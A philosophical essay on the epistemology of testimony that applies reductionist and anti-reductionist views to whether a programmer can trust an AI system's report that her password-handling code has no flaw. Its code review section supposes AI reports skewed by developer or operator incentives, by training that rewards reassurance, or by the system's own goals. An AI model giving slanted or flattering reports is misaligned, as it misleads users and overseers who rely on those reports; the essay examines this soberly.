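# Whether to believe an AI system when its incentives are unknown: the epistemology of testimony from interested sources

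## Testimony, justification and interested sources

In philosophy, testimony is telling others that something is so, in speech or writing, as a source of belief for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it occurs whenever one person tells another something, so a weather report, the dosage on a medicine bottle and a friend's remark about a film all count. The epistemology (theory of knowledge) of testimony asks when a hearer does well to believe what a speaker tells her. Philosophers use "speaker" and "hearer" for writers and readers too.

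People depend on testimony for most of what they believe they know. In a 1992 list reproduced by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady named everyday matters that many people have never investigated themselves: how babies are born, the circulation of the blood, the geography of the world, the laws of their own country, and the great distance of the stars. Anyone could check one or two of these but not all of them, and most attempts would rely on someone else's map, textbook or instrument.

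This dependence usually benefits the hearer. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that other people are generally mistaken no more often than the hearer is, and that they know things she does not. The main danger, they argue, is that other people's interests often overlap with the hearer's but rarely match them exactly.

Some philosophers define testimony more narrowly. Coady's definition, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, requires among other things that the speaker have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Critics reply that a person with a terrible record on a subject still testifies when she speaks about it, even if nobody should listen. The broad definition is better suited to studying doubtful sources, because under the narrow one many of them would not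 count as testifying. Philosophers also dispute whether an AI system can testify.

### Truth, justification and knowledge

A belief is true if things are as the believer takes them to be, however she formed it. It is justified if she holds it on a proper basis, such as evidence or a reliable way of forming beliefs. Testimonial justification is whatever makes it epistemically proper to believe something on another person's word. A belief can also be proper in a non-epistemic sense. For example, accepting a friend's excuse may be kind or tactful even if the excuse is not well supported.

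A belief can be true without being justified, as when a gambler feels sure a horse will win and happens to be right, and a patient who accepts a careful doctor's diagnosis can be fully justified even if the diagnosis is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the main controversy with two cases. In one, a friend whom the hearer knows to be a highly reliable sports reporter tells her that her team won last night. In the other, a stranger about whom she knows nothing tells her the same thing. Her belief is clearly justified in the first case and much less clearly so in the second. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that she may believe the stranger unless she has a reason not to.

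Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives one of his cases. A man has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and he validly infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but by luck Brown is in Barcelona. The man's inferred belief is justified and true, but it hardly counts as knowledge.

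Testimony produces cases of the same kind, including one from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg about a speaker with a motive. Wilma has long known Fred to be a reliable speaker, so she believes him when he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. This time Fred has made the story up because he has an ulterior motive for wanting her to believe it, but Barney happens to have been at the conference. Wilma's belief is true and she has not been careless, yet she does not seem to know where Barney was. Accounts of testimony differ over whether she is even justified. Some consider only how well she has judged Fred, while others also require that Fred produced his testimony in a sound way.

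Justification is the most useful of these notions for a hearer deciding whether to believe a report. She cannot check the report against the truth, because if she could, she would not need it. Wilma, for example, could not have known from her position that Fred was lying that day.

### Two kinds of defeater

A hearer can lose her justification for believing a claim when she gains a defeater, a reason that takes it away. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls rebutting and undercutting. For testimony, a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the source.

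*Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates a rebutting defeater with a guest who spoons something into her coffee from a bowl labelled "sugar" and finds that the coffee tastes of salt. The label is written testimony, and the taste is a reason to think it false. Suppose instead that, before she tastes the coffee, her host mentions that a previous tenant wrote the labels and nobody has kept to them since. This remark is an undercutting defeater. The bowl may well contain sugar, but the label no longer gives her a reason to think so, and she should suspend judgement if she has no other reason.

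A speaker's motive normally works like the host's remark. A salesman's commission on a car weakens the support that his word gives to his claims about it. The commission does not make the car any worse, and a buyer who concludes from it that the car must be faulty has made a mistake.

Defeaters can be defeated too. If the guest learns that her host says this about the labels to tease every visitor, she may trust the labels again.

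A fact that the hearer has no hint of, however, may prevent knowledge without removing justification. Suppose, to adapt an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and that red lamps are shining on them. If he doesn't know about the lamps, they may prevent him from knowing the colour of the widgets, but he is still justified in believing what he sees. Once the superintendent tells him about the lamps, he is no longer justified. Some philosophers call both the hidden fact and the discovered one a defeater. Here the word means only a reason that the hearer has, so Fred's motive was not a defeater for Wilma, because she had no hint of it.

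### Competence and sincerity

A speaker can say something false because she is mistaken or because she is lying. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defines trustworthiness in terms of sincerity and competence. A speaker is trustworthy in making a particular statement if she is sincere, meaning that she believes what she says, and competent on its subject, meaning that if she sincerely made the statement on that occasion, it would be true. If she meets both conditions, the statement is true.

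The definition applies to one statement at a time, so a habitual liar can be trustworthy in a single remark, and a hearer may be able to tell. A true statement does not prove that the speaker is trustworthy, since someone who tries to lie but has the facts wrong may say something true by accident, as Fred did.

Sperber and colleagues draw nearly the same line, requiring an informant to be competent and benevolent. A benevolent informant, in their sense, intends to share genuine information with this audience, and they note that she can lack this intention out of indifference as well as malice. A speaker who does not care whether her words are true therefore fails the benevolence requirement, as a liar does, even if she has no wish to harm anyone.

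Error and lying call for different checks. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that a car's brakes are in order. If she worries that he is mistaken, she can ask whether he took the wheels off, whether he knows the model, and whether his earlier verdicts were right. If she worries that he is lying, most of these answers won't help, because a skilled mechanic who has inspected the brakes thoroughly is well placed to lie about them. She needs to ask what he stands to gain or lose, for example whether he is selling the car or would lose her business if the brakes failed. A second competent mechanic will probably catch an honest mistake, but he offers no protection against a lie if he works for the same garage.

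Fricker is fairly optimistic that hearers can detect insincerity without knowing a speaker's motives. She thinks that expert deceivers are few and that a lie very often shows in the speaker's manner, so a hearer may assume sincerity by default as long as she stays alert for signs of deceit. Fricker lets the hearer assume competence in the same way only on subjects about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On anything harder, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

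The evidence that Sperber and colleagues review counts against optimism about judging speakers by their manner. Research on lie detection finds that people are poor at spotting lies from non-verbal behaviour, even after training and even when the liars are three-year-olds. Hearers may also know something about the subject and the speaker's situation, but the speaker's manner alone gives them very little to go on, so they have to rely more on what they know of the speaker's motives.

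### Interested sources

An interested source gains if the hearer believes a given claim, whether or not the claim is true. A car dealer who says a car is sound is an interested source, because he gets his money even if the car is bad. The definition excludes many speakers who want to be believed. For example, a passenger who shouts that a lorry is coming gains from the driver believing him only if there is a lorry.

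Whether a source is interested depends on the claim. A car dealer has a stake in whether a buyer believes a car is sound, but usually none in whether the buyer believes it is Tuesday, though a discount that ends on Tuesday may create one. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Her knowledge of prints is the same in both cases, so a long record of accurate remarks about other people's prints is good evidence of her competence but weak evidence of her sincerity when she is selling her own.

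An interested source can still be honest. A dealer may say a car is sound because it is. Sperber and colleagues observe that a speaker who aims only at an effect on her audience should choose whatever information is most likely to produce it, true or false. They add that when the truth would serve equally well, it is usually easier to manage. Interest can also make sincere testimony less reliable. A dealer who has talked himself into admiring his own stock believes what he says, but his judgement of it is still less reliable than a stranger's.

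A hearer may know that a speaker has an ulterior motive, as when a dealer works on commission. She may know, or come close enough to knowing, that the speaker has none, as when a passer-by tells her the time. Or she may be uncertain, in one of two ways. She may not know whether a motive exists, like the reader of a glowing restaurant review that may or may not be an advertisement. Or she may know that one exists but not what it favours, like a client who knows that her financial adviser earns more on one of two funds but has no idea which.

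Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance* asks what people should make of experts when they do not know which ones are subject to biases, and suggests that people are often, if not mostly, in this situation. He notes that lacking good grounds to trust someone's sincerity is not always the same as having good grounds to distrust it. Fricker draws the same distinction between definite evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy and a circumstance that merely raises the question. If mere ignorance of a speaker's motive counted as a defeater, hearers would lose their justification for much of what they believe on the word of strangers. But if it never counted, a speaker with a well-hidden motive would have the same standing as one with none.

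### The code review case

A programmer changes the part of an application that handles passwords and asks an AI system to review the change before it goes live. The system reports that the change has no security flaw. She lacks the expertise to check the report, and she does not know whether the system has an incentive to report no flaw.

She can't use several of the ordinary checks here. A report of a flaw in a certain line would tell her where to look or what to show a colleague, but a report of no flaws doesn't. She has no face or tone of voice to study. Nearly everyone is right about their own name, but the same isn't true of security, so she can't presume that the system is competent. A good score on test code with known flaws would help with the worry about competence, but if something pushes the system's reports one way on live code and not on the tests, she would still be in the same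 position as Joan's customer.

It is disputed whether an AI system can gain anything, and so whether it can be an interested source in the way a dealer is. The broader word "incentive" avoids this problem because it covers anything that pushes an AI system's outputs toward a claim regardless of whether the claim is true. Such an incentive could come from four places.

- The developer, meaning the company that built the system, has interests of its own. If it also sells the system as a writer of code, reviews that seldom find flaws make its product look good.
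- The operator, meaning the business that offers the system to users inside some service, may want reviews to go quickly and customers to leave content, and may set the system up accordingly.
- The training may have favoured reassuring reports, for instance because the people who scored the system's answers liked them better. In that case the push exists although nobody intended it.
- The system may have goals of its own that the claim would serve. Whether present systems have any is a separate question, but the user cannot rule it out by reading the report.

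Incentives can also favour alarm over reassurance. An operator that sells security repairs would profit from reports of flaws, and training that penalised every missed flaw could make a system raise alarms over sound code. So the user does not know whether there is an incentive or, if there is, which claim it favours. These are the two kinds of ignorance described above, but unlike Wilma, she is aware of them.

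Is a hearer justified in believing a source when she cannot tell whether it has an incentive to say what it does? Which account of testimonial justification, if any, permits the programmer to believe that her code has no security flaw because an AI system reported that it has none?

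## Reductionism and the demand for evidence about the speaker

Reductionists would tell the programmer that she needs evidence about the AI system before she may believe its report. Their central claim is the positive-reasons thesis. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if two conditions hold:

- She has positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and these reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony.
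- She has no defeater still in force.

Reductionism gets its name from the claim that a hearer's justification for believing testimony reduces to what perception, memory and inference already supply. She perceives that someone has said something, remembers how such statements have turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true. Many reductionists argue that hearers need positive reasons to believe a speaker, because otherwise gullibility could be justified. For example, a hearer could justifiably believe a random blogger as long as she had never learned anything against him.

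### Hume on witnesses

The thesis goes back at least to David Hume's *Of Miracles*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume asks whether testimony could ever establish a miracle, and his answer depends on a general account of witnesses. He argues that nothing in a statement itself connects it with the fact it reports, so people can learn only from experience that the two usually go together. If experience had not shown that people have fairly good memories, commonly incline to the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie, nobody would have any reason to trust a witness. In Fricker's terms, a good memory contributes to competence, and the other two qualities to sincerity.

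Hume wants the hearer to weigh conflicting experience. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave her in doubt, while a hundred against one give her fairly strong assurance. He says she should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have a doubtful character, hesitate, protest too violently, or "have an interest in what they affirm". Interest lowers her confidence in the same way as hesitation does, by as much as experience warrants, but Hume does not claim that an interested witness is lying.

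Hume considers many motives besides money. A believer may know that his story of a miracle is false and keep telling it, with the best intentions, because he thinks it serves a holy cause. Vanity and self-interest can also influence him. Gossip has motives too. Hume remarks that in country towns, two young people of equal condition can't meet twice before the whole neighbourhood assumes they will marry, because people enjoy being the first to report such news. Sensible hearers therefore wait for better evidence. Hume also considers motives for honesty. He thinks full assurance requires, among other things, witnesses who have a reputation to lose and who report events so public that a lie would certainly be exposed.

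O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, notes that most commentators read Hume as a reductionist. It is less clear what the hearer must have experience of, since Hume sometimes speaks of the truthfulness of human testimony as a whole and sometimes of how often a particular kind of report has matched a particular kind of fact. Later reductionists have disagreed in much the same way.

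### Global and local reductionism

Global reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. If S is the speaker and p is what she says, the inference runs:

1. S said that p.
2. Testimony is generally reliable, so most of what people say is true.
3. Therefore, probably, p.

Local reductionists hold that the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion:

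1. S said that p.
2. S is reliable on this occasion, on this subject and in these circumstances.
3. Therefore, probably, p.

Suppose a friend says that he has a new puppy. A global reductionist would have the hearer rely on the fact that people mostly say true things, and a local reductionist on what she knows of this friend, or of how people talk about their pets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the inference that could serve either side, in which the hearer reasons from the past reliability of the speaker "or people like" her on similar matters. This inference is global if everyone counts as being like the speaker, and very nearly local if only people with her knowledge, situation and motives do.

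Hearers rarely go through such steps. They usually just believe what they are told, and anti-reductionists often conclude that no inference is involved. According to the encyclopedia, Robert Audi replies that a belief can form directly and still be justified by other beliefs that the hearer could cite in its support. *Testimony and inferential justification*, which draws on the philosopher Anna-Sara Malmgren's work on kinds of inference, similarly argues that the objection assumes too simple a picture of how one belief depends on others. Both replies seem right as far as they go. Someone who recognises a friend's handwriting doesn't reason about it either, but her belief about who wrote the letter still depends on what she knows of her friend's writing.

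### Fricker's case for the local form

Fricker responds to an argument that people often gain knowledge from testimony, even though they can't in general confirm that a speaker is trustworthy. They must therefore have a right to trust speakers without confirmation. Fricker accepts that people gain knowledge this way but argues that they can confirm a speaker's trustworthiness. She thinks the claim that they can't looks plausible only because philosophers confuse this task with confirming, without relying on any testimony, that testimony as a whole is reliable. That larger task is hopeless, since every child acquires her language and her picture of the world by simply trusting others, but it is often easy to confirm that one speaker is trustworthy in one statement.

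She also argues that the general claim would not be enough to justify believing a particular assertion, even if someone could establish it. Most assertions might be true while the circumstances of a given one make it doubtful, and a normally reliable person deserves less trust about a matter in which she is emotionally involved. The general claim isn't necessary either, since a notoriously inaccurate person can be relied on about whether she has a headache.

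Fricker thinks a hearer should judge a speaker by trying to explain why she said what she did. When a reliable acquaintance claims to have seen flying saucers, people wonder whether she has gone mad, was tricked, is joking, or really saw them. Whether to believe her depends on which explanation is best. This is why Fricker thinks a speaker's past accuracy is useful but not the best guide. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, whose past experience gave it every reason to expect food from the woman who one day killed it. If the chicken had understood why the woman fed it, it would not have relied on that experience.

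Much of a hearer's alertness to signs of deceit works without conscious thought, so none of this requires the vetting an intelligence service carries out. "She seemed perfectly normal" can be an adequate defence of believing someone. But Fricker adds that people are less ready to accept a statement without checking the speaker's credentials when its truth matters a great deal. Someone asking a passer-by for the time therefore needs less evidence about the speaker than a programmer who is about to release a change to password handling to the public.

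### Objections and replies

The best-known objection is that the search for positive reasons goes in a circle. To find out whether Alice usually tells the truth, a hearer may need Bill to confirm what Alice said. To trust Bill, she may need Carly, and to trust Carly, she will have to go back to Alice or Bill, or on to a fourth person who raises the same question. Coady made this objection to global reductionism in 1992, adding that a hearer can't escape the circle by checking facts herself because she could never check a fair sample of them.

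Local reductionists avoid much of this. The hearer can visit her friend and look at the puppy, and enough such visits give her a reason to trust him about pets that doesn't depend on Bill or Carly. Most cases are less simple, and for these Fricker relaxes the requirement. She counts a reason for trusting a speaker as non-circular if it does not rely on that speaker's own testimony, so it may rely on what other people have told the hearer. This is a concession, because the positive-reasons thesis as stated above rules out testimony altogether. A hearer who meets only Fricker's standard can't trace her justification back to her own senses. Fricker doesn't believe the hearer should have to, and thinks it is a mistake to want to justify all beliefs from testimony at once, from outside.

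Another reply uses probability. Several philosophers, including Alvin Goldman in a 1999 book, have offered a Bayesian analysis of how a hearer can acquire positive reasons, meaning one that uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. For a report that p, the rule says:

odds of p after the report = odds of p before it × (probability that S says p if p is true ÷ probability that S says p if p is false)

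The hearer needs some idea of how much likelier S is to say p when it is true than when it is false, but she need not have checked p or assume that S is honest. Agreement between speakers can help her judge this. Suppose a visitor asks two strangers, separately, which of ten streets the station is on, and they name the same one. If both know the answer, they will agree. If both are guessing at random, they will agree only one time in ten. Their agreement therefore favours the view that they know over the view that they are guessing by ten to one, before she has checked the street. Her evidence is that they both said it, which she heard for herself, so she has not taken either one's word for it. The argument requires that nothing else makes the answers agree. If a café owner pays both of them to send visitors down his street, they will agree just as reliably, wherever the station is.

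Fricker herself objected that testimony is a "rag-bag" category, made up of statements that vary in how likely they are to be true. People are very good at reporting which music they like and much worse at reporting on politics, so the average reliability of everything people say is of little use in judging any one statement. This counts heavily against the global inference, but the local inference already takes the subject into account.

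Small children are a harder case for any reductionist. A three-year-old surely learns things from her parents, but she has not lived long enough to collect evidence that they are reliable. Fricker suggests that children understand very early that people can lie, and that the objection may really be to the idea that knowledge requires justification. In later work she exempts children from the demand for evidence but keeps it for adults. The exemption looks a little ad hoc, but it doesn't affect the case where the hearer is an adult programmer.

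The last case concerns a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way and learns that her hotel is three blocks down the road. She seems justified in believing him, yet she knows nothing about him. Tim Kenyon (2013) replies that a hearer who knows little about the speaker can still use information from the context. She may notice that the man is carrying groceries and seems to live nearby, that hotels are easy to know about, and that he gains nothing by misdirecting her. Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues that people can't help drawing on their memories and beliefs whenever they accept testimony, so beliefs based only on a stranger's word may not exist. The reply works, but the traveller's evidence is then largely about the man's motive. If he were standing at the door of a rival hotel, she would lose her reason to think him indifferent and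 have much less to go on.

The same is true of four cases that John Greco uses to show that neither reductionism nor anti-reductionism fits every case. Croce (2022) discusses them in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*. A police investigator questioning a possibly uncooperative witness and a recruiter hearing about an applicant's experience seem to need evidence before they believe what they are told. Pupils whose teacher says that France is in Europe, and a child whose parent says there is milk in the fridge, do not. Greco explains that the investigator and the recruiter are bringing new information into a community, which calls for stricter checks than passing on what the community already knows. Croce objects that the answer depends on where one draws the community's boundaries, since the applicant's former colleagues already know his history. Motive offers a simpler explanation.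 The applicant gains if the recruiter believes him, whether or not he has the experience, and the witness may have something to hide. Teachers and parents rarely gain anything from a falsehood about France or milk.

Critics also cite research on lie detection to argue against any duty to watch for lies. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, answers that laboratory results on behavioural cues do not show that hearers fail to detect lies in daily life, where they can draw on background social knowledge.

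### Motive as a rival explanation

Some reductionists, including Peter Lipton and Malmgren, describe the hearer's reasoning as inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts a claim because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Gilbert Harman described how this works for testimony in a passage reprinted in *Inferring and Explaining*. The hearer first infers that the speaker said p because he believes it, rather than because "he has something to gain by so testifying" or because he misspoke. She then infers that he believes p because he witnessed it, rather than because he hallucinated or misremembered. Fricker's later chapter *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Receipt of Testimony* develops the idea into a form of local reductionism, in which the hearer builds a small psychological theory of the speaker and accepts what he says only if, on that theory, he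 is expressing knowledge.

A speaker's known motive gives us another possible explanation for what he says. A dealer may say that a car is sound because he knows it is, because he wants to sell it, or both. But if he would have said the same about a faulty car, we don't need the car's soundness to explain his words, and they are not much evidence of it.

In the global inference, the dealer's motive undermines the step from the premise to the conclusion. Most of what people say may still be true, but his statement is no longer a typical one. In the local inference, the motive undermines the premise that the speaker is reliable on this occasion, and his past accuracy does little to restore that premise, as with Joan and her prints. In the Bayesian version, it raises the probability that he would say p if p were false. Suppose that half of the cars on a lot are sound, and that an honest mechanic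 describes 95 per cent of the sound cars and 10 per cent of the faulty ones as sound. If he says that a car is sound, the probability that it is rises from 50 to about 90 per cent. If a dealer describes 95 per cent of the sound cars and 80 per cent of the faulty ones as sound, the same statement from him raises the probability only to about 54 per cent.

When the hearer doesn't know whether there is a motive, she can't rule out the rival explanation, but she has no particular reason to accept it either. She knows that S said that p, but the local inference also needs the premise that S is reliable on this occasion, which depends in part on whether there is a motive. Between people, Fricker's presumption of sincerity often fills this gap. Fricker bases the presumption on the fact, which she takes to be common knowledge, that nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere. In a community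 where this was not so, she says, the presumption would not hold.

The programmer has no such common knowledge about AI systems. People know from experience roughly how often a helpful stranger lies, but nobody has comparable everyday experience of how often something distorts an AI system's reports. The way a report reads is poor evidence, because a system can phrase a false report as smoothly as a true one. She also cannot presume that the system is competent on a subject like security. By the reductionist's standard, she should therefore suspend judgement about the code, though she need not think that it has a flaw or that the system is biased. The reductionist need not decide whether the programmer's ignorance of the system's incentives counts as a defeater, because she does not yet have any justification for it to defeat.

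### The regress among AI systems

She could look for the missing premise by asking a second AI system to check the review, or by reading the developer's published results on how well the system finds flaws. Each gives her another statement that she needs a reason to believe. The developer sells the system, so it gains if customers think its reviews are reliable. The second system may come from the same developer, or have learned from similar data under similar scoring. If so, whatever biases one toward reassurance may also bias the other, and their agreement would be no better evidence than that of the two strangers paid by the café owner. If she turns to an outside tester, she may find that he used an AI system to grade thousands of reviews that no person had time to read, and that he relied on the developer's account of how it trained the system he was testing. The case is like that of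 Alice, Bill and Carly, except that some of the sources may be copies of each other.

Human testimony avoids this circularity partly because people check so much of it in ordinary life. Someone told about a puppy can see whether it is there, and a traveller told that a hotel is three blocks away can walk there and find out. But a security flaw can sit unnoticed in working code for years, so the programmer could use the system for a long time without being able to tell good reviews from bad ones.

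Fricker's relaxed standard helps a little. It lets the programmer rely on other people's testimony about the system, so relying on the developer's word is not circular in Fricker's sense. But the developer is an interested source, and the programmer needs an independent reason to believe what it says. She might get one from a security specialist who has no stake in the system, who reads code by hand, and whose work she has grounds to trust. If he reads her change, she will have his word that it is sound and will hardly need the system's. He would help her more by checking a sample of the system's earlier reviews and counting the flaws it missed. That would give her evidence about the system but, like a good score on test code, it would not prove that nothing biases the report on her own change.

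## Anti-reductionism and the presumptive right to believe

According to anti-reductionists, the programmer may believe the AI system's report without first having evidence about the system. They hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what she is told, which she loses if she has a reason against believing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if she has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true. Reductionists also require the absence of defeaters, so the two sides disagree only about whether that is enough to justify her belief.

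Anti-reductionism easily accounts for the small child and the lost traveller, who are hard cases for reductionists. This makes the view attractive, but it doesn't explain why believing people without evidence should be a good way to reach the truth. Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge each tried to explain this. An ordinary hearer doesn't need to know their arguments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coady and Burge give reasons for accepting testimony but don't require hearers to base their beliefs on them.

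### Reid's two dispositions

Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, compared testimony with perception in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), which *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints. In both, he thought, the mind passes from a sign to a belief about what the sign stands for. Someone who presses her hand on a table has a sensation and believes that the table is hard, without first establishing that her sense of touch is reliable. Reid thought that people are made to take each other's words in much the same way. Modern anti-reductionists usually read him as arguing roughly as follows:

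1. People have a natural tendency to speak the truth, and they lie only when something tempts them to.
2. People have a natural tendency to believe what others tell them, which experience later limits.
3. These tendencies match, so a hearer who believes people without evidence usually ends up with true beliefs.
4. A natural way of forming beliefs that usually gives true ones justifies them, unless the hearer has a reason for doubt.

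Reid defends the first premise by observing that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. He compares telling the truth to eating, which people do from appetite, and lying to taking medicine, which people do only for some further purpose. He argues that morality and prudence don't explain why people tell the truth, because children do so before they understand either, and he notices no such motive in himself on ordinary occasions.

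For the second premise, he argues that if people learned to trust from experience, trust would be weakest in childhood and grow with age, but children trust most. He adds that without an inclination to believe each other, most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they are told.

Reid goes too far in claiming that children invariably tell the truth, since even three-year-olds can lie, but his argument requires only that lies be comparatively rare. His exception for temptation limits the argument more. If people naturally speak the truth when not tempted to lie, the argument supports a presumption in favour of untempted speakers but gives very little support to believing a dealer about his own car. Reid himself says that the disinterestedness, character and number of witnesses can give testimony a strength beside which its natural authority is "very inconsiderable".

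A hearer who doesn't know whether a speaker is tempted therefore has to rely on temptation being uncommon. Reid's evidence for this comes from humans. An AI system that learned from human writing might have picked up something like a tendency to state truths, but neither the behaviour of children nor Reid's reflection on his own motives gives the programmer a reason to think it has.

### Coady's argument from public language

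Coady, in his 1992 book *Testimony*, attacks the idea that people merely discovered that most reports are true. He asks the reader to imagine a community of Martians who have a public language but whose reports turn out, whenever anyone checks them, to have no connection with the facts. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If Hume is right that only experience shows testimony to be reliable, experience might have shown the opposite, and such a community is possible.
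2. To interpret the Martians' language, a visitor would have to match their words with the circumstances in which they use them.
3. Since their reports have no connection with the facts, he would find no such match. He would have no ground for taking any utterance to be a report that, say, there is a tree in the garden. Martian children would have the same difficulty in learning the language.
4. So nothing would make these utterances reports about trees or gardens, and the community is not possible after all.
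5. Therefore, wherever people make reports in a public language, a good many of the reports must be true.

The argument resembles the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that nobody can interpret a speaker without taking her to be right about most things.

Coady's conclusion is plausible for the simple statements from which people learn what words mean, but it leaves room for a great deal of falsehood elsewhere. Car dealers could lie about every gearbox they sold, and people would still know what "gearbox" means from mechanics and drivers who use the word honestly. The dealers' lies would deceive no one if buyers didn't understand them. Likewise, the programmer can be sure what "no security flaw" means without any assurance that AI systems use the phrase truthfully. Fricker's objection to global reductionism, that a general truth about testimony doesn't settle a particular case, also applies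 here.

### Burge's argument from rational sources

Burge, an American philosopher, bases the presumption on what it is to be rational, in a 1993 paper called "Content Preservation". He defends what he calls the Acceptance Principle. A person is entitled to accept something that is presented to her as true and that she understands, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the core of the argument in three steps:

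1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, because making meaningful statements takes a being that has beliefs and intentions and uses reasons to form them.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being forms mostly true beliefs, corrects its mistakes, and doesn't make assertions about matters on which it isn't competent.
3. So an intelligible message is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to.

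Each sign is fallible, and a hearer can have reason to disregard it. None of the steps is specific to human beings, and Graham remarks that the argument would apply equally to a Martian or an intelligent blob.

The weak point is sincerity, since a perfectly rational speaker may have good reason to lie. Graham admits that for a long time he could not see why rational beings should reliably say what they believe. Batoon, in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, calls this the rational deception objection. He develops a bold reply, that lying is never rational, and traces it to Kant's prohibition on lying.

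Burge concedes that a lie can be rational in the sense that it serves the liar's interests. But he thinks reason has several functions, which include helping a person get what she wants and presenting the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar uses reason for the first purpose at the expense of the second, so there is something less than fully rational about her, even if lying was the rational thing to do all things considered. Burge thinks we may presume that a rational person is not being irrational in any respect on a given occasion. A hearer may therefore presume that a speaker is sincere unless there is a special reason to suspect that her private interests are at work.

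Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. One of his objections is that a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. An animal's camouflage has the function of hiding it from predators even if most animals with that colouring get eaten. So even if reason has the function of presenting the truth to others, it might often fail to do so in ordinary conditions. Graham also doubts that Burge can infer that reason serves truth between persons from the claim that it serves truth impersonally. I think this second objection is more serious for interested sources, because a confidence trickster needs his reason to give him accurate beliefs about his victim, and he uses those beliefs to deceive.

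Burge's view also covers cases in which the speaker lies. As Graham explains it, a hearer is entitled to a belief if her ability to understand and accept statements is working properly and is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people developed that ability. If she wanders unawares into a town of habitual liars, she has left normal conditions, but she keeps her entitlement until she has a reason to think something is wrong. Burge would therefore count Wilma as justified in believing Fred. The programmer's position is less clear. Nobody acquired the ability to understand speech by talking to AI systems, and she knows that she is dealing with a new kind of source. This knowledge arguably gives her a reason to doubt that conditions are normal.

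### Burge on relying on computers

Burge discussed reliance on machines directly in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to 1,834 basic graphs (networks of points and lines) and having a computer check every one. The calculation was too long for any person to follow in full. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who believe the theorem therefore rely on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. On his view, they trust the computer much as a chemist trusts a thermometer.

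Burge disagreed. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof may rely on her memory of having already proved a lemma, without first testing how good her memory is. Burge treated the computer in a similar way, as a resource for reasoning. He held that people are entitled by default to accept its intelligible printouts as true, but would lose that entitlement if they learned that the machine was malfunctioning.

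Appel and Haken understood what their program did, which sets their case apart from the programmer's. They could say which graph it was checking and by what steps, and a patient mathematician could have taken the same steps. Some philosophers who accept Burge's view of the four-colour proof deny that it extends to large language models, since nobody can follow in this way how a model gets from question to answer. The difference matters for motives as well as errors, because Appel and Haken could inspect their program for anything that favoured the result they hoped for, and the programmer can't do this with the system that reviewed her code.

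Burge later gave up his claim that a belief based on someone's word can be warranted purely a priori, meaning without any support from sense experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he came to regard this claim as a large mistake, because a hearer has to perceive the words before she can accept them, but he kept the Acceptance Principle. The change presumably affects whether the readers of a print-out have a priori knowledge of the theorem, but it doesn't affect whether they may believe it.

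### The blogger and the aliens' notebook

Critics who think that the presumptive right licenses gullibility often cite the case of the anonymous blogger, which comes from Fricker.

An anti-reductionist can reply that almost any real reader has a defeater. She knows that people write online under invented names, that some of them are selling something, and that an anonymous writer loses little if he turns out to be wrong. This general knowledge about bloggers is a reason to doubt this one, a strong reason if he says that a certain pill cures insomnia and a weak one if he says that it rained at his house on Sunday. A reader who knew nothing about the internet would be in a position more like a child's, and it is much less obvious that she would be irrational to believe him. The case is therefore not a clear example of a hearer without defeaters who ought not to believe.

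The philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a case that is hard to answer with this reply. A person sees some aliens drop a notebook and reads in it, in what appears to be English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no background knowledge about aliens. She doesn't know whether they usually tell the truth, whether the notebook is a diary or a novel, or even whether the marks mean what they would mean in English. She has no evidence against the story either, yet it seems irrational to believe it. Lackey, who also rejects reductionism, concludes that a hearer needs at least some positive reasons to believe what she is told.

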